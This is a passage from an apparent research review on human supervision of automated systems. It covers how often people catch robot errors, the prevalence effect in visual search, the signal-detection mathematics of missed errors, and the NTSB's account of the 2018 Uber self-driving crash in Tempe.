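The errors were very easy to correct, however. If every retry carried the same risk, a run at 45% would include about two and a half failed pickups on average, and each needed only a click. The study shows that alerts keep the work tolerable, but White and colleagues don't report how often people answered them wrongly, by clicking "continue" when the gripper was empty or "try again" when it already held the cup.

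Both Worcester studies found that people will put up with an unreliable robot if its errors are easy to fix. This is good for output, but it also means that an employer can't count on staff to stop using a robot that often goes wrong.

### Correcting the robot through a headset

Software can't flag an object it has missed, so a person has to compare what the robot detected with what is there. *Happily Error After* (Wozniak, Stower and colleagues, 2023) tested two ways of doing this with 56 people in Stockholm. A toy hammer, a screwdriver and a banana lay in front of a robot arm, and in every trial the team made the system miss one of them.

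Participants saw a virtual scene with the two detected objects, alongside live camera images of the real table. They selected the missing object from a menu and moved it into position. A virtual robot rehearsed the pickup, and the real arm then copied it. Each participant did this four times in a virtual-reality headset and four times with a screen, mouse and keyboard. The table gives the averages from the first trial with each interface, which was for practice.

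| Measure | Virtual reality | Screen |
|---|---|---|
| Time until the person added the missing object | 81 s | 35 s |
| Time from then until the rehearsal | 135 s | 114 s |
| Distance from the object's true position | 5 cm | 4 cm |
| Number of times the person added the object | 1.15 | 3.07 |

The headset more than doubled the time people took to add the object, but it reduced repeated additions. The differences in the other two rows were not statistically significant.

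In the next three trials, people got faster with the headset but not with the screen. They added the object sooner with whichever interface they used second, so practice at the task explains part of the gain. Overall, they positioned the object faster with the headset, but no more accurately. Most people preferred the headset, although some expected discomfort or headaches from wearing it for more than half an hour, which would be a serious drawback over a whole shift.

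Wozniak and colleagues also noticed that many participants moved objects the robot had already found, to improve the objects' positions. Some also tried to rotate them, which the robot didn't need. People can introduce errors this way, by adjusting things that were fine while fixing something else. The experiment didn't measure whether these changes made the positions better or worse.

A headset changes both what people see and how they control the robot, so it is hard to know which change helps. In *Mixed Reality Outperforms Virtual Reality for Remote Error Resolution in Pick-and-Place Tasks*, Kumar, Simangunsong and colleagues (2025) therefore used the same headset and controller for three displays. They recruited 21 people at Monash University in Australia and analysed the results of 20.

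In their scenario, a robot arm had scattered six cubes around its workspace and stopped. The participants, who knew what had gone wrong, had to find each cube, have the robot lift it, check a sticker underneath to see whether the cube was damaged, and send it to the right bin. One display showed two camera feeds. The virtual-reality display added a computer-generated copy of the robot and its table. The mixed-reality display placed the virtual robot on a real table in front of the person, who could still see the room and their own arms.

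People took 3 minutes 57 seconds on average to finish with mixed reality, about 7% less time than with virtual reality (4:15) or the cameras alone (4:16). Mixed reality's usability score, out of 100, was about 11 points higher than the cameras' and 9 points higher than virtual reality's. Its workload score was 5.5 points lower than the cameras' but not significantly different from virtual reality's.

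These gains are modest. Kumar and colleagues used three arrangements of cubes, and one took at least 25 seconds longer than the others, so the position of the cubes mattered more than the choice of display. Some people pressed "finish" before they had dealt with every cube, which shortened the attempt by about a minute for each cube left behind, though the team allowed for this in its analysis. A warehouse manager who looked only at completion times could think that workers who missed items were simply working faster.

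### Retraining a robot on the spot

All these interfaces help someone correct the current error. *iTeach* (Jaykumar P, Salvato and colleagues, 2024) uses a mixed-reality headset to turn corrections into training data. The wearer walks beside a mobile robot and sees outlines of the objects it has detected drawn over the real scene. If the software has missed an object or merged two into one, the wearer can correct it.

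1. The wearer moves the objects apart by hand while the system records a video of 5 to 10 seconds.
2. In the last frame, where the objects no longer overlap, the wearer looks at each one and marks it with a voice command.
3. Software traces the marked objects back through the video, so the cluttered early frames also gain labels.
4. The system retrains the detector and keeps the new version if it does better than the old one.

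The team estimates that a person spends about 20 seconds on each scene, which yields 150 to 300 labelled images. Marking takes 5 to 10 seconds per object, so a crowded shelf would take longer than that. The robot is ready to try again 15 to 25 minutes after the failure.

With training data from 30 scenes, the detector's score on cluttered real-world images rose from 26.1 to 80.7 out of 100. The score combines how well the detector's outlines cover the objects, how closely they follow the edges, and what share of objects is outlined accurately. The final score is probably slightly too high, because the team chose which version to keep using the same test images, which came from only three scenes.

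The robot's handling of objects improved much less. In a standard set of tabletop tasks, successful grasps rose from 71 to 74 in 100 attempts, and completed pick-and-place tasks from 65 to 72. Differences this small could be due to chance. The original detector already did well on tabletop images, which left less room for improvement there than on cluttered sofas and stairs. A large gain in perception on difficult scenes may not improve the robot's everyday work as much.

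As with the retrained parcel and raspberry robots, these results measure how good the robot became, not how reliably people correct it. One experienced operator collected all the training data and deliberately steered the robot towards clutter, where failures were more likely. In a separate test, 12 people, half of them without experience of robotics or mixed reality, marked objects very accurately, with boxes that overlapped the reference boxes by about 95%. But Jaykumar P and colleagues didn't measure how often people overlook a bad outline, which matters most for silent errors.

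### How far the results carry over

These tests differ from most workplaces mainly in how often the robots failed. Even the most reliable of the faulty robots in the cup-stacking tests had a 15% chance of failing at each pickup, about ten times the rate at which Plus One's established robots request human help. People tend to miss more errors when errors are rare (the prevalence effect), so the high catch rate at Worcester probably overstates how well people would catch the errors of a robot that seldom fails.

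In a Berlin experiment reported in *Lean back or lean in?* (Cymek, Truckenbrodt and Onnasch, 2023), 42 students searched 320 pictures of circuit boards for 96 defects. Half the students worked alone. The others believed that a robot arm had already inspected their boards and marked the defects it found in red. The marks were all correct for the first three-quarters of the session, and then the robot missed five defects.

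On average, students who checked after the robot found 3.3 of those five (66%), while students who worked alone found 4.2 (84%). Both groups uncovered almost the whole surface of each board, so the students checking the robot's work apparently looked in the right places but paid less attention. Measures such as eye tracking could miss this kind of lapse, because a person can look at an error without noticing it.

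The robot alone would have missed five of the 96 defects. A student checking its work missed fewer than two, provided they kept its correct marks. A student working alone with a 16% miss rate would have missed about 15. Working with the robot made people less attentive, but the robot and the person together still did better than either would have alone.

Laboratory volunteers also have little to do except watch the robot. Stiber, Khan and colleagues (2026), in *Signal or 'Noise'*, put a coffee-making robot in a university hallway for about three weeks and programmed it to make occasional mistakes, such as omitting the cup. The 49 people who used it reacted to 42 of its 43 errors, but they took 19 seconds on average, and some took far longer. Many of these reactions were only a smile or a remark. Phones distracted people in 38% of visits, and three of the seven people who came back for more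 coffee began to walk away or look at something else while the robot worked.

Little was at stake, and the robot fixed its programmed errors itself, so its customers had less reason to hurry than a worker watching a blade. They physically assisted the robot after 44% of errors and, more troublingly, some of this help caused new mistakes because the robot couldn't recognise what they had done. Some people also mistook normal behaviour, such as the robot's tight grip on the cups, for a fault. Stiber and colleagues don't give a rate of wrong corrections, but these incidents show how such corrections happen outside a laboratory.

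Tests with planted errors also miss errors that their designers did not think of. *Human-in-the-loop error detection in an object organization task with a social robot* (2024) describes a test in which 31 people arranged objects on a shelf and then checked a robot's account of where everything was. The robot used a working object detector, and its errors were unplanned. Participants often tried harder arrangements to find its limits, which provoked failures that a script would not have included. Staff who have seen such failures may have a better idea of where to look for errors later. Twenty-three of the participants preferred the robot to report by both speech and a picture.

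None of these experiments compared rested people with tired ones, or bare hands with gloved ones. Most of the interfaces used a mouse or a hand-held controller, which are awkward in thick gloves. The gaze and voice commands in iTeach might suit a gloved worker better, if the headset can be worn with a visor and the worker's mask doesn't muffle their voice. But iTeach also requires the person to move the objects apart by hand, which a robot in a glovebox is meant to avoid.

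## Why people miss errors that seldom occur

People miss a larger share of targets when targets are rare. This prevalence effect could make a reliable robot's errors especially hard to catch. Most research on the effect uses still images, such as X-rays of luggage, mammograms and photographs of blood cells. The searchers were mostly students at a screen, and the experiments did not test tired people or people in gloves and masks. The images also stayed still until the searcher had finished, whereas a robot arm can move while a person is still checking it.

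In a well-known laboratory experiment, people searched pictures resembling luggage X-rays for tools. They missed 7% of the tools when half the pictures contained one, 16% when one in ten did, and 30% when one in a hundred did (reported in Kunar, 2022, *The optimal use of computer aided detection to find low prevalence cancers*).

### Stopping sooner and wanting more evidence

The usual explanation has two parts. When targets are rare, people stop searching sooner, so they may never look at the target. They also want stronger evidence before they call something a target, so they may look straight at it and dismiss it. A worker at the glovebox might glance at the gripper and turn away before the blade comes into view, or might see the glint and decide it is probably a wet patch on the rag.

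Eye tracking supports the idea that people stop searching early. Kunar cites a study in which people made fewer eye movements when targets were rare, and more often failed to look at the target. People also differ a good deal in how long they search. In *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* (Peltier and Becker, 2017), 141 students looked for a letter T among 24 similar shapes, with a T present 10% of the time. Students who searched longer before answering "absent" tended to be more accurate, with a correlation of 0.79.

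Slowing a hasty person down may not help. Peltier and Becker describe earlier experiments in which forcing people to answer more slowly did not improve their detection of rare targets.

It is also unclear how people at work learn when to stop searching. Many theories assume that they adjust after hearing about their misses, but most jobs don't provide that feedback. Becker, Rodriguez and Pontious (2022), in *Quitting thresholds in visual search are impacted by target present detection times*, found that without such feedback, the time people took to find targets influenced how long they searched when there was no target. A robot's supervisor may therefore learn how long to look from the errors they do find, which tend to be the obvious ones.

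The evidence for a stricter standard of proof is broader. *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) pooled 62 comparisons from 29 publications. Rarity made people much less willing to answer "present", by about 1.8 standard deviations, but did not consistently change how well they could tell targets from other things. If early stopping caused most of the misses, that ability should have fallen too, because people get no evidence from a target they never look at. The stricter standard therefore seems to matter more than early stopping on average.

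The true shift is probably smaller than 1.8. Small studies reported the largest shifts, which can happen when journals favour striking results, and Caruso and colleagues could get usable data for fewer than half of the roughly 140 qualifying comparisons.

*Use-inspired basic research in medical image perception* (Wolfe, 2016) describes the opposite shift in experiments with very common targets, where people missed fewer targets but raised more false alarms. People may therefore make more wrong corrections to a newly installed robot that often goes wrong, and miss more errors when a robot is reliable.

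### Why a good checker may miss 90% of errors

Signal detection theory, a mathematical account of decisions made on uncertain evidence, shows how large the shift could reasonably be. Suppose that each item the robot handles gives the worker an impression of how wrong it looks, expressed as a number. Correct items score 0 on average and errors score d′ (pronounced "d-prime"), and the scores for each follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1. Sensitivity, or how well the worker can tell errors from correct items, is measured by d′, which is a different quantity from d in the formula for the residual error rate.

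The two curves overlap, so the worker needs a cut-off, called the criterion. Call it k. The worker objects whenever the impression exceeds k, which gives

share of errors missed = Φ(k − d′)

share of correct items wrongly queried = 1 − Φ(k)

where Φ is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below a given value.

To make as few mistakes as possible, the worker should object only when an error is the likelier explanation, after allowing for how common errors are. If p is the prevalence of errors, the best criterion is

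k = d′/2 + ln[(1 − p)/p] / d′

If d′ is 2 and half the items are errors, the logarithm of the ratio of correct items to errors is zero and k is 1, so the worker misses Φ(−1), or about 16%, of the errors. If d′ stays the same but only 1% of the items are errors, the logarithm of 99 is about 4.6 and k rises to 3.3, so the worker misses about 90% of the errors.

In 10,000 items with 100 errors, this worker misses 90 errors and wrongly queries about 5 correct items, making 95 mistakes. Someone who never objected would make 100. If the worker had kept the criterion at 1, they would have caught 84 of the errors but wrongly queried about 1,570 correct items. Someone who misses nine errors in ten may therefore be neither careless nor unskilled. An employer who scores checkers by the percentage of answers they get right rewards them for letting most errors through.

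The calculation changes if a miss is worse than a false alarm. If a miss costs M times as much, the best criterion becomes

k = d′/2 + ln[(1 − p)/(pM)] / d′

The table applies this to the same 10,000 items.

| Cost of a miss, in false alarms | Best criterion | Errors missed, out of 100 | False alarms, out of 9,900 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.3 | 90 | 5 |
| 10 | 2.1 | 56 | 160 |
| 99 | 1.0 | 16 | 1,570 |
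| 1,000 | −0.2 | 2 | 5,560 |

If a miss is 99 times as bad as a false alarm, its seriousness exactly offsets its rarity, and the criterion returns to where it was when half the items were errors. Missing a blade in a soft-waste bag could easily be worse than that. But if a miss is 1,000 times as bad, the worker should stop the robot more often than not, and few employers would tolerate that for long. A clearer view would help more. If better lighting or a clean window raised d′ to 3, then at the ratio of 99 the worker would miss about 7 errors and raise about 660 false alarms, fewer of both than with the poorer view.

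### How far people shift

People become more reluctant to report a target when targets are rare, but not as reluctant as they would need to be to maximise accuracy. The 7% miss rate in the luggage experiment at 50% prevalence fits a sensitivity (d′) of about 3. Someone with that sensitivity who was trying only to maximise accuracy would miss about 22% of targets at 10% prevalence and 51% at 1%. The actual miss rates were 16% and 30%. People may have given misses some extra weight, or they may not have adjusted fully to how rare the tools were, but the miss rates alone don't show which.

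A more direct test is to reward people more for finding rare targets. Hadjipanayi, Ludwig and Kent (2023), in *Graded prioritisation of targets in search*, did this online, with 36 people in each experiment. Participants looked for any of three targets under a time limit and earned points towards a £25 lottery. When rarer targets earned more points, people found them faster and missed fewer of them than when all targets earned the same. But a target's rarity still affected performance more than its reward did.

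Earlier studies disagree about how well people combine reward and rarity. Hadjipanayi and colleagues mention one in which people did so about as well as an ideal calculation would, and others that found the opposite. A chance in a £25 lottery is a weak incentive compared with the risk of somebody getting hurt, so these experiments may underestimate how far people shift when the stakes are high.

### The same cancers in the clinic and the laboratory

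Radiologists who screen for breast cancer know that a missed cancer can be fatal. In *If You Don’t Find It Often, You Often Don’t Find It* (2013), Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe tested whether radiologists too miss more cancers when cancers are rare. Over nine months, the researchers slipped 100 mammograms, half of them showing cancer, into the normal work of 14 radiologists at a large hospital. They added the mammograms slowly enough that only about 1% of those the radiologists read showed cancer, compared with the usual 0.3%.

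Nine months after this phase ended, six of the radiologists read all 100 cases, half of which showed cancer, in a laboratory session lasting about three hours.

| | Clinic, about 1% cancers | Laboratory, 50% cancers |
|---|---|---|
| Cancers missed | 30% | 12% |
| Clear cases reported as abnormal | 20% | 27% |

The difference in misses was statistically significant, but the difference in false alarms was not. Of the 15 cancers that radiologists missed in the clinic, all six laboratory readers found the same seven, and at least one reader found each of the other eight, so the cancers were visible to trained readers.

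The clinic and the laboratory differed in more than prevalence. Readers in the laboratory knew that they were in an experiment and that no patient depended on their answers. In the clinic, a single radiologist read each case, and the six who later took part in the laboratory session did only 41% of those readings. The clinical readings always came first, though Evans and colleagues removed any laboratory reading of a case that the same radiologist had already seen. They argue that motivation should have been higher in the clinic, which would have reduced misses there. But a clinic may have more interruptions than a laboratory, and these could increase misses whatever the prevalence.

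The false alarms are a further reason for caution. If rarity had only made the radiologists more reluctant to report a cancer, then under signal detection theory the rise in misses from 12% to 30% should have come with a fall in false alarms from 27% to about 10%, but they fell only to 20%. With 50 cancer-free cases, part of that gap may be chance. If chance doesn't explain all of it, the radiologists were also worse at telling cancers from healthy tissue in the clinic, either because they stopped searching sooner or because the settings differed in some other way.

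Wolfe, one of the experimenters, suggests that low prevalence may account for perhaps half of the cancers that screening misses. This is plausible, but it assumes that these other differences mattered little. The experiment is still the closest thing to a test of the prevalence effect in skilled people doing a job with serious consequences.

### When a majority vote makes things worse

Having several people check each item and vote on the answer can increase misses rather than reduce them. *Managing Cognitive Bias in Human Labeling Operations for Rare-Event AI* (Epping, Caplin and colleagues, 2026) shows how, by reanalysing an experiment in which students sorted photographs of white blood cells into "blasts", which are cancerous, and other cells. When 10% of the cells were blasts, and the students knew this, each student missed 51.1% of the blasts on average.

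Suppose three people vote, and each is right with probability p, independently of the others. The majority is right if all three are right or if exactly two are, so

P(majority right) = p³ + 3p²(1 − p)

If each person is right 70% of the time, the majority is right 78% of the time. At 50%, the vote makes no difference. If each person is right 40% of the time, the majority is right 35% of the time, because the vote strengthens whichever answer most people favour. For the students' average of 48.9%, the formula gives a majority accuracy of 48.4%.

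That loss is tiny, but it means that adding two more people would not have helped. In the students' actual votes, misses at 10% prevalence also increased as the number of voters rose from one to seven. At 25% prevalence, extra voters reduced misses.

Real votes also break the formula's assumption of independence. If everybody expects blasts to be rare, they all lean towards "no blast" on the same doubtful cells, so each additional opinion is worth less than the formula implies.

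The problem lies in the majority rule. A workplace could instead let any one person stop the robot, so an error would get through only if everyone missed it. Three people who each miss 51.1% of errors independently would all miss an error about 13% of the time. The true figure would be higher because people tend to miss the same errors, and the robot would stop needlessly more often.

### Changing what people expect

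Epping and colleagues then ran a field experiment on DiagnosUs, a platform where people compete for small prizes by labelling medical images. The 290 participants labelled images of blood cells. For a third of the images, they learned the right answer straight after giving their own. Blasts made up 20% of the images without feedback, and either 20% or 50% of the images with feedback, depending on the participant.

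People in the 20% group missed roughly 35% to 40% of the blasts in the main stream. Those who received balanced feedback missed fewer but raised more false alarms, so their errors were split more evenly between the two types. The main stream was the same for both groups, so the feedback appears to have changed people's beliefs about how common blasts were.

This fits the analysis by Caruso and colleagues, who found a larger prevalence effect in experiments that gave feedback after every answer than in those that gave none. People learn from feedback how common targets are, so they come to expect few when it keeps confirming that there was nothing to find, and more when it includes many targets.

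Caruso and colleagues add that laboratory studies with constant feedback may overstate the effect in workplaces where people seldom learn whether they were right. Supervising a robot probably falls between these two cases. Nobody checks the supervisor's answers, but an hour without incident can feel like proof that nothing was wrong, even if a few errors went unnoticed.

The field experiment also tested a mathematical correction called recalibration. Some participants gave the probability that a cell was a blast instead of a yes or no. The researchers then adjusted each probability p to a new value f with the formula

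ln[f/(1 − f)] = α ln[p/(1 − p)] + β

They chose α and β to make the adjusted answers match the truth as closely as possible on the feedback images. Here α stretches or compresses the answers, and β moves them all up or down.

Adjusting each person's answers separately made the results worse. In the group whose feedback contained 20% blasts, the individual miss rate rose to about 60%. The researchers then averaged nine people's adjusted answers for each image, but the averages were still much too low. For example, about three-quarters of the cells that the crowd rated 29% to 43% likely to be blasts were blasts.

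Applying the formula again, to the crowd's averages, moved many of these cells above 50%. Misses fell to about 9%, compared with 28% for a simple majority of nine yes-or-no answers, and false alarms were only about 3%.

A worker watching a blade can't wait for nine opinions and a calculation, but the method would suit less urgent work, such as checking the stored answers from Plus One's crew chiefs before using them to train a robot. Mistakes in such labels can carry over to the software. A neural network that Epping and colleagues trained on the simple yes-or-no labels missed 24% of the blasts.

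### When software marks the suspicious places

Computer-aided detection software marks possible cancers on a mammogram for a person to judge. It resembles a robot that flags some of its errors and leaves the rest for a person to find. People tend to do better when the software is right and worse when it is wrong, and the timing of the marks can change how the gain compares with the loss.

Kunar tested this on students she had trained to recognise cancers in mammograms. In each of two conditions, they viewed 1,000 images, of which 100 contained a cancer. The software put a red box around the cancer in 60 of those 100, put the box in the wrong place in 20, and left 20 unmarked. It also put a box on a quarter of the images without cancer. In one condition, the box appeared with the image. In the other, the students searched and answered first, then saw the image again with any box in place and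 gave a final answer.

Students missed 21% of the cancers when they searched before seeing the box, compared with 29% when the box appeared immediately. Searching first did not increase false alarms. But when the box was right, searching first raised the share of missed cancers from 6% to 11%, apparently because some students stuck to their earlier decision that an image was clear.

Most of the benefit of searching first came from images where the box was in the wrong place. There was no significant difference for cancers with no box, the closest match to silent errors. Searching first seems to protect people from a misleading mark, but this experiment gives little reason to think it helps them find what the software missed completely.

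Even the benefit for misplaced boxes may be overstated. The students had to say only whether a cancer was present, not where it was. They spent about half a second on the second look and one and a quarter seconds on the first. Some may have seen a box in the wrong place, assumed they had missed something there, and changed their answer to "present". That answer would have counted as correct even if they never saw the cancer. A worker who did the same might stop the robot and then correct the wrong object.

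Better software could also reverse the result. If Kunar's overall figures count every cancer equally, searching first lowered detection by 5 percentage points when the box was right and raised it by about 27 points otherwise. At those rates, showing the box immediately would lead to fewer misses once the software marked more than about 85% of cancers correctly. But people might rely more on such software and do even worse when it failed, which would raise that threshold.

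People missed more cancers when they could choose whether to see the software's box. In another of Kunar's experiments, the students could ask for the box after giving a first answer, and they did so for only 34% of the images. They missed 32% of the cancers, compared with 26% when the box appeared automatically, but they raised fewer false alarms (17% compared with 30%).

The format of the advice matters too. In *The message matters*, Patterson and Kunar (2024) replaced the box with a written message beside the mammogram, in four experiments with 152 students altogether. Overall, students missed more cancers when the software failed to warn them. The gap was larger when the software labelled every image, including those it classified as clear ("Cancer Absent"), than when it left those images unlabelled. Students missed the fewest cancers overall when only suspicious images had a message,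 which read "Cancer Present".

These experiments suggest that a green tick on a robot's display after every pick may reassure the supervisor even about picks that went wrong. Designers could leave the screen blank instead, which might be safer, but this needs testing because nobody in the experiments was supervising a robot.

### Silent errors in computer code

Programmers face a similar problem when an AI agent writes code that looks finished. In *Looks Fine to Me* (2026), Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues gave 36 people six short programming tasks each to complete with such an agent. The agent's code was correct in two tasks. In two others, it had a defect that made an automatic check fail, with a comment explaining the problem. In the remaining two, the code had a silent defect but passed the check. Participants knew the check covered only the basics.

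Participants fixed 28 of the 71 silent defects. In 79% of the cases where they failed to fix the defect, they rated their confidence that the code was right at 4 or 5 out of 5. Rarity can't explain these misses, because two-thirds of the tasks had a defect of some kind.

People did some checking beyond the automatic test in 65 of the 71 cases, so lack of effort doesn't explain the missed errors either. But they often only reran the example provided or asked the agent to look over its own work. In 35 cases, they produced evidence that could reveal the defect. They misread that evidence in five of those cases, recognised the defect in the other 30, and fixed it in 26. They fixed two more defects by other routes.

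The order of the tasks also seemed to matter. People fixed 12 of 24 silent defects that came right after a visible failure, but only 1 of 11 when one correct task came in between. Visible failures seem to have made people more careful, but only until the next correct task.

However, the 24 cases came from only 12 people and the 11 from only six, and the tasks varied in difficulty, with success rates from 8% to 75%. The difference remained after the researchers adjusted for difficulty. But when they compared all the silent defects before a visible failure with all those after one, the success rates were almost the same, at close to 40%. Dissanayake and colleagues call the result suggestive, which seems fair.

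If the effect is real, supervisors are most alert just after the robot visibly fails, which would favour crew chiefs, who answer calls all day.

However, frequent failures of one kind may not keep people alert to another. Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026) found in *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* that planting targets and telling people the answers afterwards mainly helped them find more of the same target. A crew chief who handles dropped parcels every few minutes might still overlook a wrong label.

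### Whether a better machine still lowers the risk

The prevalence effect implies that people miss a larger share of a machine's errors as the machine improves. This doesn't necessarily make the work more dangerous, because fewer silent errors go uncaught as long as their rate falls by a larger factor than the missed share rises.

In the luggage experiment, it clearly would. The table treats each tool as a silent error.

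| Prevalence | Share missed | Errors surviving per 10,000 cases |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 7% | 350 |
| 10% | 16% | 160 |
| 1% | 30% | 30 |

From the first row to the last, errors become 50 times rarer and people miss about four times the share, so far fewer errors survive. The harm from the prevalence effect is also limited, because people can't miss more than 100% of errors. If people miss 30% of errors when a machine's error rate is 1%, then a machine with an error rate below 0.3% will leave fewer uncorrected errors even if its supervisor catches none.

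People also tend to raise fewer false alarms when errors are rare. They need more evidence before objecting, so the rate at which they wrongly change correct outputs should fall as the machine improves.

A modest improvement carries more risk, because it could lead people to stop checking. Suppose a robot's silent error rate falls from 1% to 0.5%, but the share of those errors that people miss rises from 30% to 80% because they now trust the robot. Missed errors would then rise from 30 to 40 per 10,000. The experiments on rarity alone don't show a jump that large, but complacency and other duties might add to the effect.

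It also matters which errors the improvement removes. Imagine 100 silent errors in 10,000 picks, 90 easy to see and 10 hard. If people miss 5% of the easy ones and half of the hard ones, between nine and ten errors go uncorrected. A new version of the software then removes all the easy errors, so the robot makes a tenth as many mistakes. But if people have stopped expecting errors and miss eight of the ten hard ones, the number that go uncorrected falls only to eight. If the hard errors are also the dangerous ones, such as failing to recognize a blade wrapped in a rag, people near the robot are less safe than before, because people now miss eight of those errors instead of five.

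Finally, the total number of surviving errors depends on how much work the machine does. In the luggage figures, lowering prevalence from 10% to 1% reduces surviving errors per case about fivefold. If a company then gave its robots six times as much work, more errors would survive in total. Its supervisors would also see fewer errors per shift, and so get less practice at catching them, unless each supervisor watched more robots.

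## Automated vehicles: the 2018 Tempe crash and remote assistance since

Someone supervising a self-driving car has to spot an error before the car reaches the hazard, unlike people searching still images for rare targets. On the night of 18 March 2018, in Tempe, Arizona, a test vehicle run by Uber's Advanced Technologies Group struck and killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across the road. Its software had detected her 5.6 seconds before the impact but never recognised her as a pedestrian. The operator, who was in the driver's seat to catch such failures, was looking down.

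The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) reconstructed the crash from the car's data and cameras in *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019). The case involved no protective equipment, and investigators found no evidence that the operator was tired, so it shows how people can fail to correct an automated system's errors even when neither is a factor.

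### The last six seconds

The car, a modified Volvo XC90, was driving itself at about 44 mph (71 km/h) along a road with working streetlights. It used radar, cameras and lidar, which measures distance with laser light. The software labelled each object it detected as a vehicle, a pedestrian, a bicycle or "other", and used the label to help predict where the object would go.

| Seconds before impact | Label | Predicted path |
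|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | None, and not in the car's way |
| 5.2 | Other | Standing still |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Standing still |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Moving along the next lane |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Switching between vehicle and other | Switching between standing still and moving along the next lane |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Standing still |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Moving along the next lane |
| 1.5 | Other | Standing still, partly in the car's lane |
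| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's lane |

The software detected the woman's approximate position throughout. But whenever it changed her label, it discarded her earlier positions, so it treated her steady walk across the road as a series of new objects, most of them apparently stationary. When a label lasted long enough to build up some history, the software predicted that a vehicle or bicycle in a lane would travel along that lane. It had no built-in assumption that pedestrians might cross away from a crosswalk, and could predict such a crossing only if it kept classifying the person as a pedestrian.

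At 1.5 seconds before impact, the software planned to steer around the pedestrian. By 1.2 seconds, she was too far into the car's lane for that to work, and the software classified the situation as an emergency.

### The delay before braking

Uber had limited the software's braking to a deceleration of 7 metres per second squared, building up no faster than 5 metres per second cubed. If avoiding a collision required more than this, the software held off braking for one second while it checked the hazard and looked for another path, or until the operator took over. Uber called this pause "action suppression" and used it because false alarms could otherwise make the car swerve or brake violently. The car did not alert the operator when the pause began.

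If the danger remained after the pause, the software braked up to its limit, but only when this would prevent the collision. Otherwise it sounded an alarm and began to slow the car gently. In Tempe the alarm came 0.2 seconds before impact, and the car hit the woman at 39 mph.

Removing the software's pause before braking would probably not have been enough to save the pedestrian. The car was about 22 metres from her when the pause began. If the software had started braking at once but kept its limit on how fast braking could build up, the car would still have hit her at about 35 mph, by a rough calculation. The car could have stopped in about 21 metres, but only with full braking from the first instant, which no driver could have managed. The limits on braking therefore mattered at least as much as the pause.

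### Where the correction failed

The system gave the operator no warning of its error until the final alarm. A tablet beside her showed the route and the car's movement but no alerts, so she had to notice the pedestrian by watching the road.

The first failure was in detection, as the operator was looking down from about 6 seconds until about 1 second before impact. Her phone was streaming a television show, and the NTSB concluded that it was at the bottom of the centre console. She had looked towards that spot for 34% of the time the car was moving on public roads, and 23 times in the last three minutes before impact.

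Investigators found that the streetlights lit the pedestrian's path well enough for her to be seen, and that nothing blocked the operator's view from the moment the software first detected her. However, the car was then coming out of a curve, where even attentive drivers tend to look along their own lane. It reached the straight stretch 3.9 seconds and about 74 metres before impact.

The NTSB calculated that an attentive driver could have stopped in time by braking fully within 1.9 seconds of reaching the straight, or within 3.5 seconds of the software's first detection. These figures appear to subtract the car's 2.1-second stopping time from the time to impact at constant speed. A car takes longer to cover the same distance when braking, so the true margins were probably nearer 2.6 and 4.2 seconds. On either estimate, an attentive driver would have had enough time to stop, but not much to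 spare.

The operator then had to complete the **diagnosis** within the remaining second, recognising a person in the road and realising that the car was not going to stop. Uber expected operators to intervene only when a collision was imminent, not because the software had mislabelled something. An attentive operator might therefore have waited to see whether the car would brake, losing some of the available time.

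**Execution** came too late. The operator began to steer 0.02 seconds before impact and braked 0.7 seconds after it.

Earlier on the same trip, about 19 minutes before the crash, the car sounded an alert that it was about to stop driving itself, and the operator took control 3 seconds later. That was not an emergency, so she may have had no reason to hurry. But if she had taken as long to respond to the pedestrian after the curve, she would have been slightly too late to stop.

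### The operator's failure and the company's choices

The NTSB concluded that the probable cause of the crash was that the operator, distracted by her phone, failed to monitor the road and the automated system. Uber banned phone use while driving, and its training covered pedestrians who cross away from crosswalks. The operator told investigators that she had been using the tablet just before the crash, but the tablet's records showed no interaction.

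The operator had been on duty in the car for about 45 minutes. Attention can decline as monitoring goes on, but video appears to show her looking at something in the console several times before the car left for the public road.

Uber's choices had made the operator's attention more important. The company at first put two people in each car, one to watch the road and one to record unusual events on a laptop. In September and October 2017, after installing a tablet that simplified the recording, it gave both jobs to one person, which let it run more test vehicles. A second person would have made it harder for the operator to watch television. That person would not have watched the road constantly, but could have spotted the pedestrian.

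Cameras recorded the operators, but supervisors rarely checked the videos, and usually only after somebody reported a possible violation. In the year before the crash, they identified 18 operators who had broken the phone rule, dismissed nine and retrained the others. Investigators found no evidence that anyone had reviewed this operator's videos. She had received an award for her performance in the last quarter of 2017.

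Uber also switched off the Volvo's own collision warning and emergency braking whenever Uber's software was controlling the car, because the two sets of radar could interfere with each other and the brakes had no rule for which system's commands took priority. After the crash, Uber solved both problems by changing its radar frequency and working with Volvo to set priorities between the systems.

The table compares what might have happened if one thing had been different.

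| Change | Likely result | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| An attentive operator | Collision avoided or less severe | NTSB analysis of sight lines and braking |
| Volvo's emergency braking left on | Collision avoided in 17 of 20 simulations, impact below 10 mph in the others | Volvo simulation, assuming perfect sensors |
| Uber's software from September 2018 | Braking more than 4 seconds before impact, no collision | Uber simulation |
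| No one-second pause, same braking limits | Impact at about 35 mph | Rough calculation from the recorded speeds |

Both companies had an interest in favourable simulations, but independent tests with a crash dummy also found that the standard Volvo could avoid such a collision or slow down substantially. The operator did not correct the error because she was distracted, but that does not explain why a car sold with automatic emergency braking depended on her to brake.

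When Uber resumed testing in December 2018, it put two people in each car again and limited its speed to 25 mph. If the driver looked away for several seconds, a camera system sounded a chime and sent a report to a supervisor. Drivers could spend no more than four hours a shift at the wheel, with a break after two.

### Losing track while only watching

A driver has to keep looking ahead, and each look updates their knowledge of who is nearby and how fast they are moving. Someone who only monitors an automated car can skip a few looks without anything going wrong. When they have to intervene, they must first work out what is happening and how the car is already responding. Researchers call this the out-of-the-loop problem.

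*Ironies of Automation*, a 1983 paper by the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge, described the underlying difficulty. Designers automate most of a job and leave a person to do the parts they could not automate. That person gets little practice, spends long periods on tiring monitoring, and must then handle rare but crucial failures. Bainbridge argued that such operators need more training than they did before automation.

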